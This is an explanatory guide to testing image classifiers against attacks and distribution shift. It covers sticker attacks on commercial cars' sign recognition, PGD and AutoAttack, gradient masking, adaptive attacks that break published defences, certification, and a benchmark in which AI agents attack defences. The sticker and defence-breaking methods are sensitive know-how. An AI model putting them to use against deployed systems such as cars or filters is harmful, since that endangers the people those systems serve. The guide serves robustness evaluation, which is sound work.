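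The number of tries can matter more than skill. If a classifier's held-out error is e and an attacker submits n unrelated, unaltered images from the same source, the chance of at least one wrong answer is

$$1-(1-e)^n .$$

An attacker who submits 14 unmodified images to a classifier with 95% held-out accuracy has a better than even chance that it will misclassify at least one. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It needs no knowledge of machine learning, and a defence that lowers held-out accuracy makes it easier. Rules outside the classifier often determine how many images an attacker can try. A social media site that bans an account after its first prohibited upload allows few attempts, whereas a phone app may allow unlimited queries.

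Attackers can also change their methods after the developer has finished. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes how online advertisers alter pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. The threat model for such a system should therefore include a date for the next test.

### Attacks on traffic signs in commercial cars

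Traffic signs are the usual example of a physical attack, and researchers have tried such attacks on cars that people can buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success against a commercial system, in real driving conditions. The result showed that such an attack was possible, but not how many cars it would work on.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025). They rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to stop a car from detecting a sign. They designed the stickers on two public networks because carmakers keep their own secret. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs, with one recognising both, which gave 30 combinations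 of car, sign, attack and public network. The researchers drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. This controlled test of real cars is closer to real use than a simulation, but it is not an observation of attacks on the road.

All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The attacks succeeded in all three runs in 2 of the 30 combinations and failed every time in the other 28, a success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the same attacks transferred between research networks 51.6% of the time on average.

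One product has a serious weakness that the average doesn't show. Both successes were against one car's stop-sign function, where two of the six combinations worked every time. Failures on other models don't matter to an attacker who can rent that car and try a few stickers. The results also don't cover an attacker who designs new stickers for a particular car. Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they counted every car sold by five brands and tested one model from each of four.

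The low success rate is partly due to how some cars store signs, which happens outside the image classifier. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. These three cars store a detected sign until they have passed its position, so a sticker has to prevent every detection on the approach.

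Suppose a camera has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and a sticker defeats each one with a probability of 90%. The sign stays hidden throughout only 35% of the time (0.9^10). A fake sign needs to fool the camera only once, because the car stores the detection. Even with a 10% probability of success on each chance, it succeeds at least once 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues accounted for stored detections, some published hiding attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the network completely. A tester should therefore count an attack as successful only if the whole system does the wrong thing, and should test hidden signs and fake signs separately.

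### Do real attackers make tiny changes?

Gilmer and colleagues object to using tiny perturbations to test security. They found well over fifty papers on defences that assume the attacker starts from a random image, can change it only slightly, and follows gradients. They could not find a real system whose attackers were bound by those rules. Their best-known counterexample is a photograph of a stop sign that has fallen over. Knocking down a sign requires no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light, from any angle and against every network. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also blows them down.

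The researchers also showed that a classifier can score well under the usual rules and still fail when the image is changed in other simple ways. They took the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which at the time nobody had broken within its l-infinity budget, and changed only the background around the digits. People could still read every digit, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a randomly placed line across the image also fooled it, after a median of six tries.

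Evidence from other branches of security also suggests that real attackers rarely use gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify anyone using gradients to craft an attack in the real world. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection, and describes changes that require no knowledge of the model as much more practical. This is moderate evidence at best for images, because network traffic has to obey technical rules that pixels don't, and successful attackers have no reason to publish their methods.

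Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, dissents in the same paper. In his view, the number of images on which a classifier fails matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find a failure, repeat it and reuse it on other networks. Gradient attacks find such failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds a reason to measure adversarial accuracy that does not depend on attackers. Networks that outperform people on ordinary images can drop to the level of guessing after a small change, so adversarial accuracy measures a kind of progress that held-out accuracy misses.

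For an evaluator, the better defence of small-perturbation tests is that they set a measurable lower standard. If one attacker can make every change that another can, and more besides, then the classifier's true accuracy against the stronger attacker can't be higher:

$$\Delta_{\text{small}} \subseteq \Delta_{\text{real}} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{accuracy against } \Delta_{\text{real}} \le \text{accuracy against } \Delta_{\text{small}} .$$

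A classifier that fails a test in which every pixel can change by a few intensity levels will also fail against anyone who can edit the image file freely, since that person can make the same changes. Passing the test doesn't show that the classifier can withstand larger changes. Nor does a failure show that stickers would fool it, because someone with a printer can't make such small adjustments to every pixel of the final image.

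Kang and colleagues provide some evidence on how well robustness to one attack carries over to others. They adversarially trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against six attacks not used in the training, including warping, compression, and fog and snow placed where they do the most damage. Each score is the network's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack.

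| l-infinity budget in training, in steps out of 255 | Held-out accuracy (%) | Score against l-infinity attacks | Mean score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with a small budget tripled the mean score on the unfamiliar attacks. A larger budget raised the l-infinity score further but reduced the score on the others. The small-perturbation test is therefore useful for spotting networks with almost no robustness, but unreliable for choosing among those that pass. Robustness to small perturbations is also far from solved. *Position* (2025), a critique of adversarial research on language models, calls small perturbations a "toy" problem and says that progress on them has still been slow, often because of careless evaluations.

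### Describing the shifts

To choose shifts, the tester lists what will differ from the training images, which usually includes sites, cameras, seasons, populations and image-processing software. Purchase records, camera metadata and a few weeks of stored images can show how often each difference occurs. Most published evidence on medical classifiers comes from simulating deployment with archived images, but some studies have observed a system in use in clinics.

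Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 archived chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and measured the AUC on new patients:

| Trained on | Same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
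|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had a much higher AUC than the others on the pooled test images, largely because the hospitals had different pneumonia rates. When its test images were separated by hospital, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as for the networks trained on one hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH, so a ranking that ignored the image and used only the hospital's pneumonia rate reached a pooled AUC of 0.861. A network can easily learn to use this shortcut. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both.

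To check this explanation, the researchers drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the scores on the pooled test set and in Indiana were statistically indistinguishable. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. A test on several sites should therefore give a separate score for each one, because a shortcut can raise the pooled score.

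Two of the study's five comparisons with outside hospitals showed no significant loss in performance, and both involved Indiana. But only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the estimates are imprecise. For the network trained at NIH, the 95% interval in Indiana ran from 0.644 to 0.807, which is consistent with a considerable loss. A test set from a new site needs enough positive cases, however many images it contains in total.

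Early networks for detecting COVID-19 could use an even stronger shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the method researchers had used to build many of them. The positive X-rays came from a public collection, largely of figures in scientific papers, and the negative ones from NIH, so any difference in style between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. On X-rays from Spanish hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Using simpler networks or a stricter definition of a positive image did no better. Performance dropped by a similar amount when the networks were trained on the Spanish images, which came from a single region, and tested on the first set of X-rays.

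The researchers then altered suspected cues directly. Technicians put a small letter on an X-ray to mark the left or right side, and its style differed between the collections. Moving a marker typical of the positive images onto a negative one raised the network's estimated odds of COVID-19. The network also depended on how patients stood in front of the machine, and that cue carried over to the Spanish images. Testing at a new hospital can therefore miss a shortcut that both hospitals share. If the tester can name a likely cue, swapping or removing it in a few hundred images is a worthwhile separate test.

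Image processing can produce a shortcut too. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that can respond to only one property, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a public set of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists, but not in three sets curated by medical professionals.

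Even within a single hospital, the data may change over time. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 network on X-rays taken up to February 2021. Its AUC was 0.76 on test patients from that set and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, with X-rays taken up to January 2022. The two periods overlap by almost eleven months, so time alone may not explain the difference.

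For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics in Thailand that used a Google system to detect diabetic eye disease. The main problem was that the system rejected poor images, and ordinary clinics produce many of them. According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system was more than 90% accurate but rejected over a fifth of the images, often because nurses had taken them in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Slow internet connections delayed other results.

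An accuracy figure that leaves out rejected images overstates how many patients get a correct answer. If a system rejects 20% of patients' images and gets 95% of the rest right, it gives a correct answer to only 76% of patients. The deployment description should therefore include the room, lighting, network connection and time available per patient.

A later report from Thailand is more favourable. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7% accuracy in detecting sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, with specialists checking every image. This result is consistent with the nurses' experience, because a system can read usable images accurately and still disrupt a clinic. Google says the model has since supported more than 600,000 screenings, which shows that clinics adopted it but not how accurate it has been there.

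### When a test can be smaller

A test is worth its cost if the result could change a decision. For attacks, the decision is often whether to accept lower held-out accuracy in return for robustness. Let A₀ and R₀ be the held-out and adversarial accuracy of an ordinary network, and A₁ and R₁ those of a robust one. If all errors cost the same, the robust network is the better choice when the share of images under attack exceeds

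$$q^{*} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{(A_0 - A_1) + (R_1 - R_0)} .$$

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which this share is 7.1%. It is about 18% for the ordinary and adversarially trained tissue-slide networks of Mouton and colleagues, and few hospitals would expect that many altered slides. But the share falls to about 2% if an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one. The calculation also leaves out the robust network's better accuracy on corrupted slides, which might justify choosing it even without attacks.

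A tester can reasonably cut the attack tests to one standard small-perturbation run if nobody outside the organisation can alter the images and nobody inside it gains from an error. The same is true if an independent person checks every answer against the original object, or if an attacker has a much easier route to the same result. In that last case, the tester should put the effort into testing the easier route. Filters for spam, pirated video and fake images meet none of these conditions, so they need the full set of attacks, repeated as attackers change their methods.

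Tests for shift are harder to leave out than tests for attacks, because shift happens without anyone intending it. The tests can be smaller if the classifier will stay at the site that supplied its training images, with the same equipment and software, and if somebody keeps checking a sample of its answers. Testing with artificial blur and noise is less useful when the tester already has plenty of labelled images from the cameras the classifier will use. A rare condition may need only a small sample if errors in it do little harm. Rarity is a poor reason to skip the test when errors are dangerous, because the average score will not show them.

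### A test plan for a skin-lesion classifier

In this invented example, a company has trained a classifier on photographs from two hospitals, all taken with one model of dermatoscope, a magnifying camera that touches the skin. The classifier sorts lesions into "refer" and "no referral". Thirty general clinics will use it. Half of their images will come from the same dermatoscope model, 35% from a newer model and 15% from phones with a clip-on lens. Clinic software compresses every image before the classifier receives it.

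Patients gain nothing from a wrong answer, but a clinic that earns money for each lesion it removes could gain from a false "refer". Its staff can retake a photograph as often as they like, edit the file before uploading it and see every answer, but they don't have the network's parameters. The doctor who checks the answer may work for the same clinic, so this check may not be independent.

| Condition in use | Expected share of images | Test | When to reduce it |
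|---|---|---|---|
| New clinics, familiar dermatoscope | 50% | Photographs from five clinics outside the training data, with a figure for each | Never before the first release |
| Newer dermatoscope | 35% | The same lesions photographed with both models | After a stable year of checks in use |
| Phone with clip-on lens | 15% | The same lesions photographed with phone and dermatoscope | If the company bars phones |
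| Compression | 100% | Held-out images passed through the clinics' own software | If the photographs above have already passed through it |
| Darker skin than in most training images | 20% | A separate figure for each range of skin tone | Never |
| Ink marks and rulers | 10% | Photographs before and after marking | If clinics photograph first and mark later |
| Tanned skin in summer | 25% | Monthly checks after release | If a full year shows no change |
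| Poor focus or light | 10% | Count of rejected photographs during two weeks in three clinics | Never before the first release |
| Repeated photographs by a dishonest clinic | Below 1% | Ten photographs of each of 300 harmless lesions, counting lesions with at least one "refer" | If the company records every retake and audits clinics |
| Edited file, attacker sees answers only | Below 1% | Black-box attack with 100 tries per image on 300 harmless lesions | If images go straight from a locked camera to the server |
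| Edited file, attacker has the parameters | Close to zero | White-box attack with an l-infinity budget of 4/255 on 1,000 images | Already the minimum; keep it as a lower standard |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one photograph can meet several conditions. Each camera and each range of skin tone needs about 200 confirmed cancers and 1,000 harmless lesions. If the classifier refers 90% of cancers, a sample of 200 cancers gives a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. The company sets the lowest acceptable figure for each row before testing begins.

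Suppose the classifier refers 90% of cancers photographed with the familiar dermatoscope, 88% with the newer one and 70% with phones. If cancers are equally common among users of each device, it refers 86.3% of cancers overall, which may look acceptable. But at a clinic that has only phones, it would miss three cancers in ten, so the company should hold back the phone version even though phones supply few of the images.

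The retake test deserves more effort than the gradient attack. If 5% of harmless lesions get a false "refer" from one photograph, 40% would get at least one from ten independent photographs. Photographs of the same lesion resemble one another, so the true figure is probably lower, and only the retake test can measure it. Adversarial training would do little to prevent these false referrals, and it would cost more than auditing clinics that retake unusually many photographs. At an attack rate of 1%, and with the same tradeoff as on the tissue slides, adversarial training would be worthwhile only if an error under attack were more than 20 times as bad as an ordinary one.

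## Measuring adversarial accuracy

The attacks testers use to measure adversarial accuracy can miss changes that would have fooled the classifier, which makes the score too high. Most of the skill in this kind of test is in ruling out that error.

### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. The gradient of the loss shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

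$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

This is the best possible attack only if the loss changes in a straight line across the whole budget, which is rarely true of a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Despite the name, it climbs the loss. Mądry and colleagues write one step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)\Big),$$

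where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces any point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. For an l-infinity budget, the whole attack on one image runs as follows:

1. Add a random change within the budget to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project. Any value more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of its permitted range, and any value outside 0–255 goes back to 0 or 255.
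5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, checking whether the classifier now gets the image wrong.
6. Restart from a new random change. The image counts as a failure if any run fools the classifier.

Suppose the budget is 8, the step size is 2, and a pixel's red value is 120, so it can range from 112 to 128. The random start puts it at 125. If each gradient step increases the red value, it moves to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. Under an l2 budget, the projection instead scales down the change to the whole image by a single factor until its l2 length is within the budget.

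Restarts help because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found peaks that were far apart but almost equally high. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Extra steps and restarts still lowered the accuracy of their adversarially trained digit classifier, which got 98.8% of unaltered digits right:

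| Attack (budget 0.3 on a 0–1 scale) | Steps | Runs per image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6 |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2 |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8 |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4 |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3 |

Running an attack for more steps doesn't replace restarting it. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose adversarial accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack increased to 100 steps. An outside evaluator then added 1,000 restarts and measured 52.9%. That run used only 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

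### AutoAttack

PGD leaves the tester to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a bad choice can make a weak network look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed most of these choices. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with a step of twice ε and checks its progress at intervals. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then continues from the best point so far.
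- **APGD with the DLR loss** uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores, and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB** searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, where PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed budget.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that bring the scores closer to a wrong answer, and stops after 5,000 queries.

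The second loss is there because cross-entropy, the usual training loss, can fail for a purely numerical reason. Suppose a network gives four classes the scores 10, 7, 4 and 1, and the top class is correct. It then assigns that class a probability of about 95%. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes none of the network's answers, but the probability of the runner-up falls to about e⁻³⁰⁰⁰, which a computer stores as zero. The gradient becomes zero too, and PGD has no direction to follow. In its basic form, the DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss is

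$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For this example it equals −0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks, because a real attacker can use whichever one works on that image. In a set of ten test images, for example, the classifier gets image 10 wrong without any attack, attack A fools it on images 1, 2 and 3, and attack B fools it on images 3 and 4.

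| Condition | Images wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 9/10 |
| Attack A | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 6/10 |
| Attack B | 3, 4, 10 | 7/10 |
| Either attack | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 5/10 |

Adversarial accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right under every attack tried. Suppose it gets 7 of 10 images right under one attack and 6 under another, but only 5 under both. Its adversarial accuracy is then 5/10, which is lower than both the average of the two scores (6.5/10) and the lower score (6/10). The same thing happens with real networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, four attacks left accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, but only 29.35% of the images survived all four. A tester can save time by running the attacks in sequence and passing on only the images that have survived so far.

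Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without adapting it to any of them. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of that from a PGD evaluation with 180 restarts, which needed much more computation.

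### A lower bound from randomized smoothing

Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy, because a permitted change that it didn't try might still make the classifier get an image wrong. Certification gives a lower bound, which is the share of images that the classifier gets right and for which there is a proof that no permitted change can alter its answer. The two bounds can be close. For one digit classifier trained with certification in mind, Croce and Hein list a proven accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 93.96%, so the true figure lies between them.

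Few networks allow such tight proofs. According to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, nobody had got exact methods to work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Their own method avoids analysing the network at all. It builds a new, "smoothed" classifier g out of any base classifier f. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to an image many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer:

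$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the next most common. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change with an l2 size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer of g. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

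With two classes, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Changing the image by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by d. This lowers the probability of the original answer most when the boundary of f is flat and perpendicular to the move, in which case the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). The answer stays the same until d reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where this probability drops to one half. With σ at 0.5, a p_A of 90% gives a certified radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16.

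Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the procedure estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the classifier's most common answer, then 100,000 more to find a cautious lower limit for p_A. If that limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns a radius, with at most a 0.1% chance that the radius is too large.

Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. At those rates, certifying the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about 42 hours, and the ImageNet validation set 64 days. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images, and proved an accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. The noise also lowers held-out accuracy, which was 67%, 57% and 44% for the three smoothed classifiers.

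Fewer copies are often enough. If all copies get the same answer, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and 3.2σ with 10,000. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000, though on ImageNet each copy passes through a denoising network with 552 million parameters and then a classifier with 305 million. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula and speeds up certification nearly tenfold.

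Another approach needs no sampling and leaves no chance of error. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose output can't change faster than a known rate K as the image changes. If the correct class leads by a margin m, no change to the image smaller than m/K can change the prediction. The largest network, with two billion parameters, reaches a certified accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 1, and a held-out accuracy of 41.0%. Smoothing had already achieved higher values for both accuracies in 2019, so a fully certain proof still means giving up a good deal of accuracy.

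A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base network, so the deployed system also has to run the noisy copies of each image. Running 100 copies took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. The certificate also covers only changes within an l2 radius. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 4/255, the usual l-infinity budget for ImageNet, amounts to an l2 change of about 6.1. That is twice the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues report, so their figures don't bound accuracy under the usual l-infinity budget.

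### How an evaluation overstates robustness

Gradient masking is the most common reason for a score that is far too high. For example, a defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD can't use it to find an attack. The network behind the rounding is no more robust than before, and an attacker who pushes enough values across a rounding threshold can still fool it.

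Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks illustrate masking. The networks come from Mądry et al., Atzmon et al., Pang et al. and Xiao et al., and the perturbation budget is about 8/255. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Network | Held-out | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
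| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On Mądry's network, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a percentage point, and the black-box Square Attack is less effective than all of them, as expected. Pang's network has no robustness, but a tester who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have reported 89.48% adversarial accuracy. The scale of the scores in Atzmon's network masks its gradients, and Croce and Hein found that dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. The network's original evaluators had avoided this problem, and their figure was only three points too high.

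Testers can check for the warning sign seen in Xiao's network, where a black-box attack lowered accuracy more than the gradient attacks did. Someone with white-box access can do everything that someone with black-box access can, so this result means the gradient attacks are failing. The size of the gap matters, though. Square Attack, which is black-box, matched or beat the other three attacks on all nine digit classifiers that Croce and Hein list. On Mądry's, it left accuracy at 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for the best of the others. A gap of two points is a reason to run the gradient attacks with more steps and restarts, while a gap of twelve suggests masking.

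A second check is to raise the budget until the classifier has to fail. With a budget of half the brightness scale, an attacker can turn every image the same flat grey, so accuracy on ten balanced classes can be no higher than 10%. With a budget of the full scale, the attacker can replace each image with a picture of something else, so accuracy should fall to 0%. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which is impossible under a working attack. The paper had used only FGSM. Accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

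The number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss soon levels off, so a thousand steps may achieve little more than the first few dozen. A tester should also vary the step size and the number of restarts, and stop only when changing any of the three no longer lowers the measured adversarial accuracy.

When these checks fail, the tester needs an adaptive attack, one written for the particular defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages: run the defended classifier on an image, make every part of it differentiable, confirm that one FGSM step raises the error, then extend that step to PGD. The second stage is usually the hardest. For the rounding defence, the tester keeps the rounding when computing the answer but ignores it when computing the gradient, so that the gradient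 can guide the attack again. For a defence that adds randomness, the tester averages the gradient over many random draws. Croce and Hein averaged 20 draws per step, and the adversarial accuracy of one randomised network fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. If the defence includes a detector that rejects suspicious images, the same change to the image must evade the detector and fool the classifier.

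### Broken defences and automated attacks

Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work has shown to be ineffective. Breaking a single defence is no longer considered a research result, so attack papers tend to break many at a time. Carlini and Wagner broke ten in 2017, Athalye and colleagues eight in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues thirteen in 2020. Several of those thirteen came with adaptive attacks by their own developers, but as Croce and colleagues describe it, new adaptive attacks broke many of them anyway. A developer's own adaptive attack is therefore weaker evidence than one from someone who gains by breaking the defence.

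Such attacks take expert time, so they are an obvious candidate for automation. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well language models can carry them out. Carlini and colleagues started with about 612,000 papers, narrowed them down to 211 that proposed distinct defences and had public code, and got the code of 46 to run, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a teaching course, rewritten to be easy to read. For each defence, an AI agent received the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and had to produce altered images. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its held-out accuracy.

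| AI system | Course exercises broken (%) | Research defences broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Best combination of agents | 87 | 37 |

The last two rows, for Opus 4 and the combination, come from the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a minimum for what newer models can do.

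The agents mostly failed while preparing the code, before they began the attack itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to classify an image correctly in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, and produced a working FGSM step on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. In one case it replaced a step that had no gradient with the sum of the image's pixels, which has a gradient that is technically nonzero but useless for the attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an obsolete version of TensorFlow.

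Someone testing a classifier can use an agent as a cheap extra attacker. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, and success is easy to verify, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered images and measure the size of the changes. An agent's failure is weak evidence of robustness, because the usual cause is a software problem.

### RobustBench

RobustBench evaluates all networks with the same standard test, AutoAttack, which its maintainers run themselves rather than relying on developers' figures. The leaderboard also shows any lower accuracy achieved by another attack and marks networks that used extra training data. When AutoAttack flags that its result may be unreliable, the maintainers try adaptive attacks and invite others to do the same. Adaptive attacks also guard against defences that developers have tuned to withstand AutoAttack and little else.

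The benchmark admits only networks that generally have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and don't solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules usually only make gradient attacks harder, and that no standard attack works reliably on all of them. The rules also exclude randomized smoothing, even though it has provable guarantees. A network's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence that it lacks robustness, but its developer has to supply results from adaptive attacks or certificates instead.

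In 2021 the leading CIFAR-10 network had a held-out accuracy of 92.23% and an adversarial accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The lowest accuracy that any attack had produced was 66.56%, so AutoAttack missed almost nothing that other attacks found. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein in 2020 measured an adversarial accuracy of 27.6% at 4/255 on an adversarially trained network with a held-out accuracy of 63.4%. They used 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about three points. Both figures are old, so the live leaderboard is a better source for comparing a new network with the best available.

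The highest attainable adversarial accuracy may be well below 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with network and training set size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people. For those images, the budget of 8/255 no longer preserves the label, so the classifier is not clearly at fault for misclassifying them.

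### Attacks absent from training

A network trained against one kind of attack may score well because it is familiar with that attack. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some kinds of attack, such as their six unfamiliar ones, out of training and using them only in the test. Their adversarial snow is lighter than random snow but causes more errors.

They test each attack at six sizes, because a single size can mislead. A network trained against l2 attacks seemed to resist slight warping of the image but failed once the warping grew stronger. The sizes run from one that barely affects a network trained against that attack to one that either pushes such a network below 25% accuracy or confuses people. Written out over the six sizes, their score for one attack A on a network M is

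$$100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of } M \text{ under } A \text{ at size } k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy from training against } A \text{ at size } k}.$$

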